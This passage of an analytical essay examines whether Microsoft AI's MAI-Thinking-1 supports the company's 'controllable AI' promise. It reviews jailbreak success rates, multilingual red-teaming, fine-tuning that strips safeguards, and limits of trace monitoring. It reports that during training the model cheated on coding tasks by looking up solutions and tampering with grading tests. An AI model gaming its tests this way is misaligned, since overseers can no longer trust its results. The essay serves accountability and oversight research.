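Once promises carry legal risk, companies also have a reason to separate their ambitious promises from their enforceable ones. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework and says its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. SB 53's ban on false statements could still apply to the policy, but a goal the company calls non-binding would be very hard to enforce.

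Passing a law doesn't guarantee compliance either. Two years after medical journals began requiring researchers to register their trials, Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to publish their results, usually within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41% of more than 4,000 trials whose results were due had met the deadline. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet collected any.

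## How would an outsider check one company's claim today?

An outsider can compare a control claim with public documents before asking the company for anything. Microsoft AI is a good example because it made the boldest promise, a "subordinate, controllable AI", and has published a lot about MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model it announced on 2 June 2026. The documents include a technical report of more than 100 pages, which covers much of what a system card would, as well as a short model card, a catalogue page for customers, a safety framework and a data summary for the European Union.

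### Does the promise cover this model?

In his essay, Suleyman made the promise about humanist superintelligence, which nobody has built. MAI-Thinking-1 is a medium-sized model that reads and writes only text, so the original promise doesn't cover it.

Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), calls the model a step towards humanist superintelligence and says the company's models "must remain subordinate technologies under human control". Its *MAI-thinking-1 model card* says the company built the model "according to Humanist Superintelligence principles".

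The post launching MAI-Thinking-1 refers to "our models", which has to include this one. But "must remain" only expresses a requirement, and the model card explains the principles as serving people instead of replacing them, without mentioning control. The fairest interpretation is that Microsoft holds MAI-Thinking-1 to the standard without stating that the model meets it. The draft code of conduct doesn't settle the matter, because it is mostly about later models.

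### The narrowest claim that Microsoft's documents support

Microsoft is more precise when it addresses customers. It writes in its catalogue entry, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), that the model has "no native tool interface". If the model writes a request to send an email, the customer's software controls whether the email is sent. Microsoft makes the customer responsible for the security boundary around every tool. It also says it hasn't evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted content, such as a stranger's email, without human oversight or controls in the surrounding software.

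On the product page, Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1*, the company adds that customers can choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning, and that the trace (its written reasoning) is "inspectable either way". Put into the seven-part template, these statements support roughly this claim:

*A business that builds an application on MAI-Thinking-1 (version 2026-06-01, untuned, hosted by Microsoft) can instruct the model, read its reasoning and decide which tools it can use, provided that a person or the surrounding software oversees any work on untrusted content.*

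Microsoft gives no failure rate or expiry date, so two of the seven blanks stay empty. The claim also doesn't cover interrupting, correcting or restoring.

Most of the control described in that sentence belongs to the customer. If the insurance broker's supplier had built its mail agent on Microsoft's model, the supplier would also have had to build the stop button. The button would be evidence more about the supplier's engineering than about the model.

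### What Microsoft tested

Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), has the most evidence on directing the model. Microsoft trained the model to rank instructions from the platform's owner, the developer and the user, using examples in which the instructions conflict. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, raters from the contractor Surge AI found the model about as good at following instructions as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.6.

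The model is harder to direct when a user is trying to break the rules. Microsoft tried about 9,500 jailbreaks on it. The simplest succeeded 4.4% of the time, those that combined several tricks 17.6%, and those that adapted to the model or continued over several turns 26.8%. Three rival models did about as well, with that last kind succeeding 25% to 32% of the time.

Microsoft's red-teamers also ran more than 2,170 scenarios during development, each lasting five to ten turns. Retraining on what they found cut successful attacks by about 22% across the highest-priority categories. This shows Microsoft could correct the model before release. But a 22% cut could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 5% to 3.9%, and the company doesn't say which.

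A separate Microsoft team and outside vendors also attacked the model. They got harmful answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay to requests that the model reliably refused in English. Microsoft says more training closed a significant part of this gap.

Tool use is the biggest omission for a control claim, because people have very little to interrupt when a model only answers questions. The in-house red team left it out, and Microsoft doesn't list it among the areas the other testers covered.

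Microsoft monitored the model's tool use during training. The model worked on software problems in isolated containers, usually with no network connection, while another AI model reviewed the sessions and people checked whatever it flagged. They caught the model cheating by looking up the published solution on the internet, retrieving it from the project's history, and tampering with the tests that graded its work. Microsoft restricted internet access and removed the later part of the project's history, but concedes that some kinds of tampering are hard to prevent. Without a miss rate, nobody can tell how much misbehaviour the monitoring overlooked.

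The software running these sessions also ended any that exceeded a limit on steps, length or time. This interrupts the model without relying on it to comply. But Microsoft lists no shutdown test in the report, so there is no result for a model that acts to continue its work after being stopped, for instance by leaving a program running in the background.

Two details of the model's training are reasons for caution about its reasoning trace, though neither proves that the trace is misleading. Microsoft shortened the reasoning it used in training, which makes the model cheaper to run but may leave a monitor less to read. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also discloses that the company's models generated some of the reasoning to accompany answers that people had already written. Reasoning written to fit an existing answer may not show how the model would have reached it.

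The data summary also raises a doubt about which version Microsoft tested. It gives the release date as 2 June 2026 but says Microsoft collected training data "as late as July 2026". The catalogue lists the version as 2026-06-01. One of these dates may be a mistake. Otherwise, Microsoft trained the model further after June, and the technical report describes an earlier version than the one that went into public preview on 12 August.

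None of this evidence applies to Microsoft's later models. MAI-Thinking-1 was still the reasoning model on the company's website on 17 November, when Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced seven other models. But 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reports that Microsoft has already finished the first stage of training a base model with nearly three times as many parameters.

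### What the safety framework adds

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, lists loss of control as one of five dangerous capabilities the company tracks. The framework's definition of loss of control nearly matches the one in the EU's Code of Practice, and describes almost the opposite of what Suleyman promised.

Microsoft describes what would count as low, medium, high or critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In February, it had no such levels yet for loss of control, the risk most relevant to its best-known promise. It explains that it is still researching how to test for this risk before release and how much of it to accept, which is reasonable given how hard the problem is.

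Microsoft also says it will publish a model's risk classification, but the model card for MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't include one, and the technical report has no section for one. In the report, Microsoft calls tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release" and gives no reason.

One possible explanation is that the model is too small. Microsoft applies the framework's first screening to models that come under laws on frontier AI, and those laws depend partly on the amount of computation used in training. The usual estimate is six calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters, and the first stages of its training used 33.55 trillion tokens:

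6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ calculations

The EU presumes that a model needs its strictest rules if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets graded, could push the total for Microsoft's model past the EU's threshold but probably not past California's. If so, SB 53's rules on frontier models don't apply to it, regardless of what Microsoft says about the model.

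While several rivals have weakened similar promises, Microsoft says in its framework that it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. But the framework sets no threshold for loss of control, so outsiders can't tell what finding would cause a pause.

Microsoft says it withholds some information to avoid helping attackers, to protect commercial secrets, and because its contracts with some data suppliers are confidential. It gives no reason for the gaps in the model card, where the entry for the acceptable use policy reads "The provider has not supplied this information", even though Microsoft is the provider. The company does publish some unflattering results. The technical report includes a long-document test on which the model scored 60% and the best result was 95%, along with Microsoft's reasons for giving that test low priority.

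Outside tests may also exist. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft has worked on AI evaluation with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, and has formed a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. The article describes these partnerships in general terms and doesn't connect them with MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft also says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that a central process verifies before release that its teams have dealt with the risks appropriately. That statement describes a procedure and includes no finding about this model.

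### The findings in one table

"Shown" means someone has published a result, and "asserted" means Microsoft has made a statement without a published result. "Absent" means only that the documents above contain nothing on the point, so a test or an incident could still exist. "Contradicted" would mean the evidence goes against the claim. Microsoft's general product terms and preview terms also bind customers and could supply some entries in the last column.

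| Power | Microsoft's own test | Outside test | Record in use | Legal commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Shown for ordinary requests, less reliable under attack: Microsoft AI, technical report | Asserted: Microsoft AI summarises vendors' findings | Absent | Absent |
| Observe | Shown in training: Microsoft AI, technical report. Asserted for customers: Microsoft AI, product page | Absent | Absent | Absent |
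| Interrupt | Asserted, through limits on training sessions: Microsoft AI, technical report | Absent | Absent | Absent: Microsoft leaves the boundary around tools to the customer, catalogue |
| Correct | Shown before release: Microsoft AI, technical report | Asserted: Microsoft AI says it reduced faults that vendors and its separate team found | Absent | Asserted, but may not cover this model: Microsoft, framework |
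| Restore | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Of the 20 cells, 13 are marked "absent" and none are marked "contradicted". A customer can reasonably expect the model to follow ordinary instructions, and can believe that Microsoft can change the model's behaviour between versions. The customer has no comparable public basis for relying on anyone to stop an agent built on the model or to undo its actions.

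The model might still do well on both counts. It can use tools only through the customer's software, so it could be easier to stop than many agents. Its limited record of use is unsurprising after less than four months in public preview. But every result in the table comes from Microsoft, so the evidence doesn't meet even the lowest level of audit, AAL-1.

### What happens when a customer tunes the model

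Suleyman wrote in June, when announcing the MAI models, that developers would be able to "tune the weights of the model themselves". Tuning means training the model further on new examples. This produces a new version, so claims about the original can't be assumed to hold for the new version until someone tests it.

In 2023 researchers removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, so a customer might weaken them by accident.

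According to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*, Microsoft removed another company's restrictions by retraining the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on topics the original had avoided, and reported that the new version responded to 99.3% of those questions. Microsoft stopped hosting that version in February 2026, but anyone can still download it.

Microsoft treats fine-tuning as substantial, and screens the model again, when the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For MAI-Thinking-1, that would mean training on the equivalent of roughly 11 trillion tokens. A business that tuned it on ten million tokens of its own documents would use about a millionth of that. Microsoft also promises to reassess some models after smaller changes that materially alter the risk, and gives the ability to fine-tune a model as an example. But this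 promise covers only models that have already had Microsoft's deeper assessment, and there is no public evidence that MAI-Thinking-1 has had one.

The customer therefore has to repeat the tests of instructions, jailbreaks and the reasoning trace. Tuning affects controls outside the model much less. If the broker's stop button cuts off the mail server, it should still work on a tuned model, although the supplier should check that the new version hasn't learned another way to send mail.

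Tuning can also change who controls a model. Suleyman wrote that the MAI models would be available through other companies, including Fireworks and Baseten. If one of them runs a copy on its own computers, it can switch that copy off, but Microsoft may not be able to.

### Five questions for Microsoft

These are the questions whose answers would change the table most:

1. **Is the model on sale the one in the June report?** If Microsoft has retrained it, most of the results in the first column describe an older version.
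2. **Has anyone told an agent built on this model to keep working after a stop command, and timed how long it took to halt?** A published result would turn "asserted" into "shown" or "contradicted" in the row for interrupting.
3. **When testers plant misbehaviour, how often does someone reading the trace miss it?** A low rate would support the claim that customers can observe the model. A high one would make "inspectable" much less useful.
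4. **Which outsiders have tested the model, what did they find, and what incidents has Microsoft recorded?** This could fill two columns, including with evidence against the claim.
5. **What will Microsoft promise in a contract about stopping, correcting and restoring, and does the promise survive tuning?** The answer would fill most of the last column.

### How to find out more

A buyer can answer some of these questions by testing the product. To support a claim that at most one stop in 1,000 is late, an automated test would need about 3,000 stops, none of them late, which would take about 50 hours at a minute each. The buyer should run the test in its own software, since that is where the stop button will be, and should include attempts to stop the model when it has been instructed to continue.

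Buyers can also ask for documents. Microsoft says in its framework that its deployment guidance for a model will summarise test results and safeguards, and that it shares suggested tests with businesses that build on its models. Under the AI Act, a company that builds an AI system for the European market on a general-purpose model is entitled to technical information from the model's developer. The EU's Code of Practice, which Microsoft has signed, normally allows 14 days to answer such a request. The data summary gives an address for enquiries about the Act. A large customer could ask to read the full red-team findings under a confidentiality agreement, and make the purchase conditional on the answer to the fifth question.

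Regulators can compel a company to hand over information that a buyer could only request. The European Commission's AI Office can require documents from Microsoft and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself. It should start by asking for the total computation used in training, which would help determine which rules apply. If Microsoft put the model through its framework, there should also be a written recommendation to the executives who approved the release, with the argument that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. That document would probably be more informative than anything Microsoft has published about the model's risks. In the United States, a state attorney general investigating misleading claims could subpoena the same records, as California did with OpenAI.

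A journalist has no such powers. Anyone can press Escape to stop a response in the public demonstration, but Microsoft's terms forbid using the demonstration for "any school or work-related activities". A journalist would do better to ask Microsoft for permission or watch a paying customer run the test.

Journalists can still reach people and records that buyers may overlook. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so reporters can send it a freedom of information request, though it may refuse on commercial or security grounds. Public bodies that buy the model may have to release their contracts. Researchers at the 18 universities may be free to say whether they have tested it, and current or former employees may know which tests Microsoft ran and left out. Reporters can also compare old and new versions of Microsoft's pages. In June, Microsoft advertised "built-in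 safety guardrails" on its *MAI-Thinking-1* product page. By November, it instead credited the safety capabilities of Foundry, the Microsoft service that hosts the model. The change may only be a rewrite, but a reporter could ask which guardrails remain when a customer runs the model somewhere else.
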